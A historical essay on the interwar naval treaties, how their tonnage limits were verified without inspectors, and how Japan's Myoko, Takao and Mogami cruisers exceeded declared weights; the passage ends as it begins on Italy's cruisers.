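# Interwar naval arms limitation as arms control without assured retaliation

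## The naval treaties, the ton they limited and how it was checked

Between 1922 and 1936 the leading naval powers signed treaties limiting their warships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922 capped the total weight of battleships and aircraft carriers held by the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy, as well as the size and guns of each ship. A London treaty of 1930 extended the totals to cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies. After Japan walked out of the talks for a second London treaty, the treaty signed in 1936 dropped the totals and kept only rules on individual ships. Those rules lapsed when war broke out in 1939.

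None of the treaties set up an inspectorate. Each government declared what its ships weighed, and the others either believed the figure or learned what they could through their own officers abroad. Japan, Italy and Germany all built ships heavier than they declared. The great powers thus relied on trust and scattered intelligence to check the limits on their main weapon, when none of them had a reserve force that could still punish an attacker after a lost battle.

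### Why the three largest navies stopped building

After the First World War, three of the victors were heading for a naval arms race. The United States had begun a programme in 1916 to match the Royal Navy and was now talking of passing it. Japan was working towards an "eight-eight" fleet of eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, points out that Britain would once have outbuilt both, but the war had left it nearly bankrupt.

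Most accounts of what happened next put money first. The fullest of these for arms control purposes is the California State College at Los Angeles Foundation's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) of the interwar agreements. It argues that economic self-interest did at least as much as the wish for peace to bring about naval limitation, both in 1922 and in earlier cases. Japan lacked the resources for a contest in costly warships, and Britain could have entered one only at great sacrifice. The United States could have afforded to win, but neither its leaders nor its voters wanted to pay for it. The study adds that when a government pleaded economy, it often meant that warships would crowd out other programmes or push up taxes, not necessarily that the country could not afford them.

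Japan had reason to accept a deal even at an unequal ratio. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* reports that Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, saw that mutual cuts could work in Japan's favour because the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japanese interests in the Pacific. According to Naval Gazing, Japan's economy was 18 per cent the size of America's, but the treaty gave it 60 per cent of America's battleship tonnage. Japanese nationalists later treated the ratio as an insult, though an open race would have left Japan much further behind.

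Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the conference in November 1921 by proposing to stop work at once on all capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the main measure of naval power) and lay down no new ones for ten years. Britain, the United States and Japan would also scrap enough old ones to come down to 600,000, 500,000 and 300,000 tons. Britain accepted most of the plan. Japan's planners wanted 70 per cent of the American figure and were ready to hold up the conference to get it. They expected to meet the American fleet in two halves, first the ships in the Pacific and then those from the Atlantic. At 70 per cent, Japan would fight the first half at odds of seven to five and hope to have enough left for the second; at 60 per cent, the odds fell to six to five. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation and knew how far Japan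 would compromise. Japan accepted 60 per cent in exchange for a ban on new fortifications and bases across most of the western Pacific.

The remaining negotiations concerned particular ships. Japan refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, which had just entered service and which schoolchildren had helped to pay for. As compensation, the Americans finished two more battleships of their newest class, and Britain gained the right to build two new ones, which became the *Nelson* and *Rodney*. Hughes had hoped to limit smaller ships in the same way, but Britain believed that it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States and Japan would accept. The treaty therefore set no limit on total cruiser numbers or tonnage. It limited only the individual ship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, which Britain chose to fit its existing *Hawkins* class. Every navy then built cruisers up to that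 limit. Britain also wanted to abolish submarines, but France refused.

### The limits

The table's Washington figures come from the official British text, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (H.M. Stationery Office, 1924). Its figures for the two London treaties come from transcriptions on NavWeaps, a website about naval weapons, titled *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* for 1930 and *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* for 1936. All weights are in long tons of 2,240 pounds (1.016 metric tonnes), the unit used in the treaties.

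| | Washington, 1922 | London, 1930 | London, 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | The same five, but Part III (totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines) bound only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan | United States, France, and the United Kingdom with Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India |
| Capital ships, total | United States and British Empire 525,000 each; Japan 315,000; France and Italy 175,000 each (5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67) | Washington totals continue; no new keels from 1931 to 1936, except tonnage already due to France and Italy | No total |
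| Capital ships, each | 35,000 tons; 16-inch guns | Unchanged | 35,000 tons; 14-inch guns, or 16-inch if any Washington signatory had not accepted the lower figure by 1 April 1937 |
| Aircraft carriers, total | United States and British Empire 135,000 each; Japan 81,000; France and Italy 60,000 each | Unchanged | No total |
| Aircraft carriers, each | 27,000 tons, with two ships of up to 33,000 allowed; 8-inch guns | Unchanged, but 6.1-inch guns on carriers of 10,000 tons or less | 23,000 tons; 6.1-inch guns |
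| Cruisers, total | No total | Guns above 6.1 inches: United States 180,000, British 146,800, Japan 108,400. Smaller guns: 143,500, 192,200 and 100,450 | No total |
| Cruisers, each | 10,000 tons; 8-inch guns | Unchanged | 8,000 tons; 6.1-inch guns; no new 8-inch cruisers before 1943 |
| Destroyers | No total | United States and British 150,000 each; Japan 105,500. Each ship 1,850 tons; 5.1-inch guns | No total |
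| Submarines | No total | 52,700 for each of the three. Each boat 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns, with a few larger ones allowed | No total; 2,000 tons; 5.1-inch guns |
| Runs until | 31 December 1936 at the earliest, on two years' notice | 31 December 1936 | End of 1942 |

The Washington totals for capital ships were ceilings on replacement tonnage, which the fleets were to reach in stages as old ships were scrapped. In the meantime, each power kept the ships listed by name. Britain's list came to 558,950 tons once its two new ships had joined the fleet, America's to 525,850 and Japan's to 301,320, so Britain and America had agreed to parity but did not yet have it.

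The 1930 treaty was more favourable to Japan than its best-known ratio, 60 per cent of the American tonnage, implies. Japan stayed at that ratio in cruisers with 8-inch guns, but was allowed 70 per cent in lighter cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. Across all the Part III categories, Japan was allowed 367,050 tons against 526,200 for the United States, or just under 70 per cent.

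France and Italy signed the 1930 treaty, but Part III did not apply to them, and the other parts would bind each only after it deposited its own ratification. Neither Japan nor Italy signed the 1936 treaty, so its limits on individual ships applied to three powers that had little reason to fear one another.

The limits also differed in how easily a foreigner could check them. Some could be checked by counting. A power that scrapped a battleship under the Washington rules had six months to remove the guns, turrets, fire-control gear and either the side armour or the engines, and eighteen months to sink the hull or break it up. Nobody could fake this work for long in a working port. Gun calibre was harder to judge from a distance. Weight was the hardest to check, and nearly every limit in the table depends on it.

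### What the treaty ton left out

Before 1922 each navy stated the size of its ships in its own way. The Washington treaty introduced a single measure, standard displacement, which it defined as the weight of the ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea". This included guns, ammunition, food, drinking water for the crew and every kind of store "intended to be carried in war", but excluded fuel and reserve feed water, the spare fresh water that a steamship carries for its boilers. Both London treaties kept this definition for surface ships almost word for word.

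The treaty gives no reason for leaving out the fuel. According to Naval Gazing, the obvious method would have been to weigh ships with an agreed fraction of their fuel, water, ammunition and provisions on board, but the Americans objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific. If fuel counted, an American cruiser of 10,000 tons would have to give up guns or armour to carry it, while an Italian cruiser meant for short trips in the Mediterranean would not. The explanation is plausible given what the American navy needed, but it comes from a secondary account, not the conference records.

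The standard condition made the limits fairer between navies but harder to verify, because no ship ever put to sea in it. A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, so anyone who knows the shape of the hull and how deep it sits can work out what it weighs. A hull 700 feet long and 100 feet wide, with tapered ends, might fill about 70 per cent of that rectangle at the waterline. Each extra foot of draught would then displace another 49,000 cubic feet of seawater, which weighs about 1,400 tons at 35 cubic feet to the long ton. On those figures a battleship 10 per cent over the 35,000-ton limit would sit two and a half feet too deep. But such a ship could also take on several thousand tons of oil, which the treaty did not count and which pushed it down by about the same amount. A foreign officer who saw a battleship low in the water could not tell whether the extra weight was illegal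 armour or legal fuel unless he knew how full the tanks were.

Honest governments also stretched the definition. The Washington treaty let each power build two aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each from hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States used two unfinished battlecruisers, which became the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, but found that it could not make good carriers out of them at that weight. It turned to another clause, which let a power add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack when modernising a ship it had retained. The Americans held that this allowance also covered the conversions. For most of the ships' careers, official lists gave their tonnage as 33,000, with a note, although the true figure was 36,000.

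The American reading was a stretch, because the clause deals with "retained" ships and with equipping "existing tonnage", and an unfinished battlecruiser is an odd example of either. But the clause does mention aircraft carriers, and the United States argued its case openly. The excess was 9 per cent, which made each carrier heavier than the largest battleship the treaty allowed anyone to build.

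Britain made use of the treaty definition's exclusion of reserve feed water for the boilers. The *Nelson* class had a layer of compartments along the sides to absorb the blast of a torpedo, and such layers work best when they hold liquid, which is heavy. The designers arranged for the water in the layer to be usable as reserve feed water, so its weight did not count towards the treaty limit. Naval Gazing, in replies to readers, describes a slightly different method, which was to keep the compartments dry most of the time so that their contents did not count. That method is hard to reconcile with the treaty text, because water that a navy means to pump in when war comes looks very like a store "intended to be carried in war", unless it is also feed water. On either account, the ship would be heavier in battle than its declared tonnage.

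Ships already complete in 1922 kept the tonnage their own navy had given them under its own system of measurement, so the treaty's fleet lists mix several kinds of ton. Uncertainty about what counted toward a ship's tonnage made the limits harder to enforce. Even if an attaché had established that a foreign cruiser weighed 10,700 tons, its owner could have answered with an argument about allowances, water or emergency stores, and two of the likely accusers had used such arguments themselves.

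### How the parties checked one another

Checking began with each government's own declarations. Under the Washington treaty, a power replacing a capital ship or carrier had to tell the others promptly when it authorised the new ship and when it laid the keel. It had to declare the ship's standard displacement, waterline length, greatest beam and mean draught, and do so again when the ship was complete. The dimensions provided a modest check on the declared weight. A hull of a given type fills a fairly predictable share of the box formed by its length, beam and draught, so a naval architect could see whether the weight fitted the size. A government that lied about weight therefore had to lie about a dimension as well, and draught was the natural choice because that part of the ship is under water.

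The 1922 treaty's reporting clause was part of its rules for replacing capital ships and carriers, and nothing in the treaty required a power to announce the particulars of a cruiser built for its own fleet. The 10,000-ton limit on cruisers therefore went eight years without a reporting requirement. The 1930 treaty required each party to send the others the displacement, dimensions and largest gun calibre of any smaller warship subject to limits, within a month of laying it down or completing it. France and Italy were bound by this requirement only if they ratified the treaty.

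The 1936 treaty required much more disclosure than earlier ones. Each party had to send its building programme in the first four months of every year. It also had to supply a long list of particulars for each ship, which now included designed horsepower and speed, type of machinery and number of guns. Power and speed are hard to falsify consistently with weight, because a heavier hull needs more power to reach the same speed. A party could not lay a keel until four months after every other party had received the particulars, and an important change to the design before then restarted the four-month wait. The information stayed confidential until the state that supplied it chose to publish it. This was the best disclosure system of the period, but the two Washington powers whose ships most needed checking, Japan and Italy, were absent.

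A government could check these declarations against the reports of its naval attachés, the officers posted to its embassies to follow the host country's navy. The California State College at Los Angeles Foundation reviewed the negotiations behind the naval treaties and concluded that the powers "apparently planned" to rely on these reports. It found that the negotiations had created no formal control agency, and it found no sign that the negotiators had considered one, so compliance depended on the signatories' good faith.

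When the Washington conference met, the negotiators already had a model for inspection in the Allied commissions that were checking disarmament inside Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. The ACDA study attributes the difference between the two arrangements to bargaining power. France and its eastern allies favoured formal supervision and had leverage at Versailles. Britain and the United States preferred to leave compliance to each nation, and their preference counted for more in the naval negotiations. The German inspections were a weak argument for supervision anyway, because the commissioners could inspect but not compel. Their complaints went to the Allied ambassadors in Paris, whose last resort was to recommend occupying German territory, which some of the Allies thought disproportionate to the offence.

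The study thought the attachés were sufficient because admiralties seldom complained of a lack of information. The one exception it allowed was American worry about Japan's Pacific islands, which foreign naval officers could not visit. The scarcity of complaints is weak evidence, since an admiralty that believed a false declaration would have had nothing to complain about. The study itself stated in 1968 that the signatories of the naval treaties appeared to have honoured them, more than twenty years after the war had opened the archives of the defeated navies. Half a century later, Naval Gazing treated "extensive cheating by the Japanese" as common knowledge.

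The same weakness affects the study's broader claim that treaties with elaborate inspection were violated more often than treaties without it. The study attributes this to the victors having imposed the inspected treaties on unwilling losers, while the naval powers had bargained freely. That is surely partly right, but inspectors also find violations that would otherwise stay hidden for longer. A comparison of detected breaches therefore cannot show whether the parties to an uninspected treaty complied or their violations went unnoticed.

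Naval Gazing, in an informal reply to a reader, estimates that false draught figures might hide excess tonnage of about 30 per cent, and that beyond this the cheating becomes steadily more obvious. That looks high for a battleship. An excess of 30 per cent on 35,000 tons is 10,500 tons, which would add seven and a half feet of draught to the hull described above, more than a full load of fuel would account for. To conceal so much, a navy would probably have had to falsify length or beam as well, and those are visible from a quay. With an excess of only 10 or 15 per cent, it could have explained the extra draught as fuel oil.

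### Revising the treaty and leaving it

The Washington treaty did not specify what would happen if one power caught another cheating. By custom, a breach by one party released the others as soon as they detected it, and the ACDA study assumes that this rule applied. The remedy was out of proportion to a small breach. A government that found a cruiser 1,000 tons too heavy could in theory declare itself free of the whole agreement, but it would then lose the limits on every fleet.

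Article XXI of the treaty allowed a power to call the others to a conference if it believed that changed circumstances had materially affected its naval security. The conference could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement. The article also required the United States to arrange a conference after eight years to consider what changes scientific and technical developments might require. A power at war could suspend most of its obligations after notifying the others. The London treaties added escalator clauses, which let parties exceed certain limits once another state's shipbuilding had made this necessary.

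Any party could end the treaty by giving two years' notice, but the treaty could not end before 31 December 1936. One party's notice ended it for all five, and they had to meet in conference within a year of that notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time for the treaty to end on the earliest possible date.

Two years' notice was reasonable given the time it took to build a battleship. The replacement tables in the Washington treaty, as printed by H.M. Stationery Office, allow three years from laying a keel to completing the ship. A power that gave notice and waited for it to expire before building would therefore not finish a battleship for about five years. If it built secretly while still bound by the treaty, it could finish one in three years, and how much of that time its rivals had left to respond depended on when they noticed.

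### What a state could afford to miss

Assured retaliation is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing its best first strike. The idea belongs to the nuclear age, when a few missile submarines hidden at sea could destroy an enemy's cities whatever had happened to their own country. No state had a comparable force in 1922. The battle fleet was the main threat to the enemy, the main protection against him and his first target. A state that lost its fleet in a decisive battle had no second force of comparable strength. It could build another if it had the shipyards and the time, and here the United States was far better placed than Japan. This industrial strength gave an attacker reason to hesitate, but it took years to produce a new fleet and could not protect islands or trade routes that might be lost in the first months. Naval Gazing notes in its comments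 that no navy ever laid down a proper battleship after entering a war and got it into action before that war was over.

Verification tolerance is the largest violation that a state is willing to risk leaving undetected. A state sets it by judging the consequences of missing a violation, so it need not match what the state's instruments can detect. The bargaining at Washington gives a rough example. Japan's planners thought that they could beat the American navy with 70 per cent of its tonnage but doubted that they could with 60. In capital ships, the difference was 52,500 tons. Spread over the nine 35,000-ton ships that Japan's allowance would eventually permit, it is about 5,800 tons a ship, an excess of 17 per cent that would add roughly four feet of draught. If the planners were right, an American government should not have been willing to miss a uniform excess of that size, which was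 near the limit of what an attaché could have distinguished from a heavy load of fuel.

This calculation is crude, because tonnage is a poor measure of fighting power and the 70 per cent figure was a staff officer's belief that no battle had tested. The ban on new capital ships also meant that such an excess could build up only slowly, over a generation of replacements. The United States, meanwhile, openly left a larger gap by not building all the ships the treaties allowed it. The ACDA study holds that nothing else significantly shifted the naval balance in the Far East until the mid-1930s. By leaving tens of thousands of legal tons unbuilt, the United States had already shown that it could tolerate a margin of some size.

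The treaty powers had no inspectors, and no retaliatory force to fall back on if they guessed wrong. How much cheating could they miss and still be safe, and did the actual cheating stay below that amount? The diplomats of 1922 never stated this question explicitly. Governments that tried to limit the training of AI models by treaty would have to answer it for computing power, which, like a ship's tonnage, is easier to declare than to measure.

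## Japan's overweight cruisers, 1924 to 1936

With new capital ships banned, the navies competed instead in the largest warship they could still lay down freely, the cruiser of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Japan built eight of these in the Myoko and Takao classes, then four ships of the Mogami class, which it declared as light cruisers of 8,500 tons. All twelve weighed more than 10,000 tons when complete. The naval staff had knowingly ordered part of the excess, part arose against the designers' wishes, and refits later added more.

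Evidence of what each person involved intended is patchy. *The Pacific War Papers* (Goldstein and Dillon, 2004) reports that Japan's armed forces destroyed documents wholesale at the end of the war, and some of the accounts it prints were reconstructed from memory. The Myoko class is the easiest to judge because there are weight figures for each stage of its design.

### The Myoko class: ten guns, and then the torpedoes as well

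Japan's navy asked for four 10,000-ton cruisers in July 1922, five months after Japan signed the Washington treaty. It wanted eight 200-millimetre (7.9-inch) guns, eight torpedo tubes, a speed of 35.5 knots and a range of 10,000 nautical miles. According to an unsigned design history on the website Weapons and Warfare, the constructor, Captain Hiraga Yuzuru, persuaded the staff to take ten guns and compensate by cutting the range to 8,000 miles and leaving out the torpedoes. He thought that torpedoes stowed inside the hull above the engines would be as dangerous to the ship as to the enemy. The design that the navy approved in August 1923 displaced exactly 10,000 long tons standard, and 11,850 metric tonnes in trial condition, with about two-thirds of the fuel and other consumables on board.

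After his promotion, Hiraga handed the work to Lieutenant Commander Fujimoto Kikuo. The navy's torpedo branch got its tubes back, first eight and later twelve, and the staff raised the number of smaller guns from four to six. Extra living quarters followed in 1928. The staff calculated that these changes would add 500 tonnes. As the approved design was already at the treaty limit, the staff must have known that the additions would exceed it. This is the best evidence of deliberate cheating in the heavy cruisers, and the calculated excess was about 5 per cent of the permitted weight.

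The *Nachi*, the first ship completed, displaced 13,338 tonnes on trial, 988 tonnes more than even the revised calculation. Two-thirds of the excess over the 1923 design was therefore unplanned. Weapons and Warfare puts the standard displacement at about 11,250 long tons. Subtracting the 1923 design's allowance for fuel and water, about 1,690 tonnes, from the trial displacement gives a slightly higher figure of 11,460 long tons. The *Nachi* was between 12 and 15 per cent over the limit.

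The extra weight harmed the ship, which is a further reason to think that most of the growth was unintended. The side armour belt had been placed for a lighter hull, and as built only six feet showed above the water amidships and one foot at the ends. The range dropped to about 7,000 miles. Weapons and Warfare says that the ship sat almost four feet too deep, which seems too much. It takes roughly 850 tons to sink a hull of this size by a foot, so the extra weight would explain less than two feet. The larger figure probably compares the ship at two different loads. Whichever figure is right, a navy that had planned for the true weight would have put the armour higher.

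Japan ran the speed trials with the ships about 950 tonnes lighter than they should have been. At 12,350 tonnes all four reached 35 knots, though only the *Nachi* and *Haguro* beat the designed 35.5. A foreign constructor who calculated the ships' weight from their speed and engine power would have arrived at the figure the staff had planned, well below the real one.

A refit between 1934 and 1936 added another 680 tons. The navy replaced the 200-millimetre guns with 203-millimetre ones, the full 8 inches the treaty allowed, and fitted heavier anti-aircraft guns, new torpedo launchers and wider bulges along the hull to keep the ship stable. The added weight was illegal because the treaty's allowance for modernisation covered only capital ships and carriers.

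### The Takao class: a heavier version of an overweight ship

Fujimoto added to the Myoko design for the four Takaos, which were laid down in 1927 and 1928 and completed in 1932. They had ten guns of a new 8-inch model, which NavWeaps dates to 1930, in mountings that could point much higher. They also had thicker armour beside the magazines, trainable torpedo tubes on deck, and a bridge the size of a small battleship's. Their speed was the same as the Myokos'. Japan declared 9,850 tons, but the usual figure for the ships as built is about 11,350.

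It is less clear than for the Myokos how much of this excess the staff planned. The *Nachi* was complete by the end of November 1928, when three of the four Takaos were already on the slipways. After weighing the *Nachi*, the navy can hardly have believed that a more heavily equipped ship of the same type would weigh less than 10,000 tons. It finished the Takaos with their full armament anyway. Even if the growth began as a miscalculation, by 1932 the navy was knowingly reporting a false tonnage.

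Those figures also went into the London treaty of 1930. The treaty's limit of 108,400 tons for Japan's 8-inch cruisers is the sum of eight ships at 10,000 tons and four older, smaller ones at 7,100. Together, the eight large ships actually displaced nearly 11,000 tons more than the treaty figure, about the weight of one extra heavy cruiser. Counting this excess would raise Japan's total from 60 per cent of the American allowance to about 66, more than halfway to the 70 per cent that its navy had demanded. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the cheating, because weight spread over eight ships could not be deployed separately like a ninth cruiser, and some of it harmed the ships more than it helped them.

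### The Mogami class: a light cruiser with a heavy one inside

The twelve 8-inch cruisers Japan already had or was building filled its allowance under the London treaty, as Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) notes. Japan could still build cruisers with guns of up to 6.1 inches, but its limit for that category was 100,450 tons in total, and older cruisers took up much of it.

A light cruiser could legally weigh as much as a heavy one, 10,000 tons, but Japan declared the new *Mogami* class at 8,500 tons per ship because every ton counted against its total allowance. If none of that allowance had been used, it would have held ten ships of 10,000 tons or nearly twelve of 8,500. The true design weight was 9,500 tons. This was a plainer lie than anything in the *Myoko* calculations, because Japan understated each ship by 1,000 tons before laying the keel. At 9,500 tons the *Mogami*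 would still have complied with the limit for a single ship, but the false figure hid 4,000 tons across the class from the limit on total tonnage.

Kure Naval Arsenal laid down the *Mogami* in October 1931. The design had fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets, twelve 24-inch torpedo tubes, and an armour belt 100 millimetres thick, rising to 140 beside the magazines. Engines of 152,000 horsepower were to drive it at 37 knots. To keep the ship to 9,500 tons, the designers cut the boilers from twelve to ten, built the superstructure of aluminium and welded the hull instead of riveting it. According to *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke, 2016), a thesis on American intelligence about Japan, a Japanese naval constructor had told American visitors eight months before the ship was laid down that his navy did not yet trust electric welding in warships.

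Trials in 1935 justified the constructor's caution. The hull welds cracked when the guns fired, and the ship was top-heavy. The navy fitted bulges to the first two ships and built them into the other two, which reduced their speed by about two knots. By then the ships weighed around 11,000 tons, or 11,200 with the bulges. Their weight had grown by 1,500 tons, in addition to the 1,000 tons that Japan had concealed at the start.

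Published figures for the *Mogami* vary widely, mostly because they describe different conditions. Warships Research's *Japanese heavy cruiser Mogami harassed* (2017) gives an "actual" displacement of 13,670 tons. This nearly matches the 13,668 tonnes that Weapons and Warfare gives for the ship on trial in 1939, when she had been refitted and carried fuel, and after the treaties had expired. Using that figure as her treaty displacement would make the violation look enormous. Another common figure, 11,169 tons on trial, is roughly 9,500 without fuel, so it probably describes the ship as designed.

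The limits ended in 1936, and in 1939 the yards replaced each ship's five triple turrets with twin 8-inch turrets. The designers had allowed for this from the start. A reader's comment on Naval Gazing claims that the turret rings were already exactly the size of those for 8-inch mountings. Each ship exchanged fifteen guns for ten heavier ones, and the extra weight reduced the *Mogami*'s speed to 34.9 knots.

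Replacing the guns broke no treaty. The *Mogami* carried guns of the permitted calibre while the limits were in force, as any visitor could have confirmed, and Japan changed them only after the limits had expired. But the ship had taken 45 months from keel to commissioning. By building the hulls early and fitting the larger guns later, Japan gained four heavy cruisers much sooner than a rival that started building on the day the treaty ended could have. Two more ships, first planned as the fifth and sixth of the class, were redesigned as the Tone class and carried 8-inch guns from completion.

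| Class (four ships each) | Declared | Designed | As built | Over the 10,000-ton limit | Where the weight came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myoko, completed 1928–29 | 10,000 | 10,000, then about 10,500 with the staff's additions | 11,250–11,460 | 12–15% | About a third ordered, two-thirds uncontrolled growth; a refit added 680 more |
| Takao, completed 1932 | 9,850 | Nominally 10,000 | About 11,350 | 13–14% | Growth that the navy had reason to expect |
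| Mogami, completed 1935–37 | 8,500 | 9,500 | About 11,000 | 10% | 1,000 understated from the start, 1,500 growth |

All weights in the table are standard displacement in long tons, with the Takao and Mogami figures rounded.

Naval Gazing calls the Mogamis probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit. They exceeded their declared weight by 29 per cent, the most of the three classes, but exceeded the treaty's limit for a single cruiser by the least. The same blog's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* argues that the treaties were still worth having, because a rival would rather face a "10,000-ton" cruiser that weighed 12,000 tons than a 20,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns. Japan's record supports this as far as size is concerned, since every class broke the limit but none exceeded it by much. Japan surely kept the excess small partly to conceal it, as nobody would have believed that a 20,000-ton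 cruiser weighed 10,000.

### Carriers outside the count

Japan also looked for ships that the treaties did not count. The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count against Japan's 81,000-ton carrier limit. In 1929 Japan used this exemption to lay down the *Ryujo*, planned at about 8,000 tons. The London treaty ended the exemption the next year by counting carriers of any size. Because the ship would now count, the navy wanted it to carry more aircraft and added a second hangar above the first, which doubled its capacity to about 48. This made the ship taller and heavier than its hull was designed for.

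Auxiliary ships gave Japan another way around the treaty limits. The London treaty exempted supply and support ships if they were slow, unarmoured and lightly armed, and in the following years Japan built submarine tenders that a shipyard could convert into carriers. Masataka Chihaya, a former Japanese naval officer whose essays Goldstein and Dillon reprint, names two, the *Taigei* and the *Tsurugizaki*, which both became light carriers. Each conversion took about a year. Until the work began, an inspector who searched the whole of either ship would have found a submarine tender, so an accurate count of Japan's carriers would not have shown how many it could have a year later.

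### The Tomozuru and the Fourth Fleet

The London treaty did not limit surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan responded with the Chidori class of torpedo boats, which had a declared displacement of 535 tons but carried most of a destroyer's armament, with three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes. On 12 March 1934 one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in heavy seas off Sasebo, and about a hundred men died. Two days later the Kure naval yard launched the cruiser *Mogami*.

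The disaster set off a review of stability across the fleet and ended Fujimoto's career as the navy's leading designer. The yards gave the surviving torpedo boats lighter guns, removed half their torpedo tubes, lowered their bridges and added ballast at the bottom of their hulls. They also rebuilt the new Hatsuharu-class destroyers, and the navy stopped that class at six ships.

Hull weakness proved as serious a problem as instability. On 26 September 1935 a typhoon caught the Fourth Fleet, a force assembled for the annual manoeuvres, in the Pacific east of Japan. The sea tore the bows off two large destroyers of the Fubuki class and killed more than fifty men. Other damaged ships included the *Ryujo*, the *Mogami* and the *Taigei*. The navy reinforced hulls throughout the fleet and went back to rivets for the parts that bore the greatest loads.

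Chihaya blames the top-heaviness on a habit of adding one piece of equipment after another until the ship could no longer carry it all. The Myokos had grown the same way. The treaty reinforced this habit, since a navy limited to fewer ships wanted each one to be stronger than its foreign equivalent. Ballast, bulges and thicker plating made the ships safer but also heavier, so after 1934 Japanese constructors who properly corrected the faults also took the ships further above their declared weight and worsened the treaty violation.

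The repairs also kept ships out of service for long periods. According to an account of British intelligence on the website Weapons and Warfare, the Royal Navy probably knew about the faults in the Mogami, Takao and Fubuki classes, and this knowledge may have contributed to a 1939 British estimate that rated the Japanese fleet at 80 per cent, a figure that originally referred to maintenance. If so, the British knew that the ships were badly overloaded and discounted Japan's strength for this reason. According to the same account, there is no sign that the rating affected British plans.

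### What London and Washington believed

Western observers were ready to believe that Japanese designers could do more with a ton than anyone else. In April 1926 the Press Association's *Japanese Cruisers* reported on the *Furutaka*, one of the four smaller cruisers that preceded the Myokos. A London naval correspondent marvelled that Japan had put six 8-inch guns and a speed of 33 knots into 7,100 tons, some 2,900 less than the new British cruisers, and wrote of the design's well-kept secret. The *Furutaka* also weighed more than 7,100 tons, which explains much of the apparent achievement. Japan's reputation for ingenuity made the figures for its next cruisers easier to accept.

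The Americans had few people to check the cruisers. *Realistic Caution and Ambivalent Optimism*, an article on American intelligence and war planning against Japan, reports that the Office of Naval Intelligence lost much of its staff after the First World War and admitted in 1928 that it lacked the men and money for its codebreaking. That left much of the work to the attachés. Pyke counts nine naval attachés in Tokyo between the wars, none trained to spot subtle changes in naval technology.

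The Americans could count Japan's ships reliably because its published naval budgets were nearly always truthful. A list of the Japanese fleet that they drew up from budgets alone in 1937 was almost entirely correct. Judging the ships' weight was harder. In May 1929 the attaché toured Sasebo and passed close enough to the *Haguro*, a Myoko-class cruiser one month old, to correct mistakes in the American drawings of the class. The ship was more than 1,000 tons over the limit, but from the quay he could correct only the outline, and the excess was in the hull and below the waterline.

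The visits then became much less useful. Sasebo had its last open inspection in February 1931, and when the Americans returned in 1936, the attaché reported that he had learned nothing of value. Japan built most of the Mogami class between those two visits. In 1935 the British attaché admitted that he did not know how efficient the Japanese fleet's weapons were and doubted whether anyone else did.

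In 1935 naval intelligence showed the *Mogami*'s announced figures to the Royal Navy's Director of Naval Construction, who reportedly answered that the Japanese "must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying". He relied on professional experience, not an inspection report or a stolen plan. His own department designed cruisers under the same treaty and knew what fifteen guns, armour and 37 knots ought to weigh. There is no comparable story about the Myokos, whose declared weight was at least close to what the staff had once intended. This suggests that a good constructor could detect an understatement of nearly 30 per cent but might well miss one of 12 or 15 per cent.

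The public figures for the *Mogami* gave grounds for suspicion but were far from proof. In July 1937 the *Proceedings* of the US Naval Institute gave the ship's dimensions, which Warships Research reproduces, as 630 by 60 by 18 feet. A fast cruiser fills a little over half of the box formed by its length, beam and draught. On that basis the *Mogami* displaced around 10,400 tons, almost 2,000 more than Japan had declared. But Japan could have attributed the difference to fuel, since the ship's tanks held about 2,400 tons of oil.

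The United States and Britain responded to the *Mogami*'s visible armament. The United States gave its new Brooklyn-class light cruisers fifteen 6-inch guns to match, and Britain enlarged its designs for the same reason. Both did so within the treaty and without accusing Japan of anything. To a government deciding what to build, the number of guns mattered more than whether the ship weighed 8,500 tons or 11,000.

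The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), an American identification sheet issued that October, ten months into the war with Japan, finally listed both an "official" weight of 8,500 tons and an "estimated" 14,000. It had the 8-inch guns right but gave the engines 90,000 horsepower instead of 152,000. American intelligence no longer believed the declared tonnage, but the sheet still gave a mean draught that fitted it, 14 feet 9 inches. At that draught the ship could weigh 8,500 tons, but to weigh 14,000 its hull would have to fill 88 per cent of the box formed by its length, beam and draught, as a barge's does.

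## Italy's overweight ships and the examination at Gibraltar in 1936

Foreign navies had to judge Japan's cruisers from the quayside and from published figures. In August 1936 the British got much better evidence about Italy's cruisers, when an accident forced an overweight one into a British dry dock at Gibraltar. British officials concluded that the ship broke the Washington limit, but their government made no formal complaint. By then Italy was also building two battleships that exceeded their own limit by several times as many tons.

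### More armour than 10,000 tons could carry

Italy laid down seven cruisers with 8-inch guns between 1925 and 1931, chiefly to confront the French fleet. Contemporaries called them "10,000-ton" cruisers, but *Italian Heavy Cruisers*, a review in *The Naval Review* of a design history by Maurizio Brescia and de Toro, notes that their standard displacements exceeded that figure.

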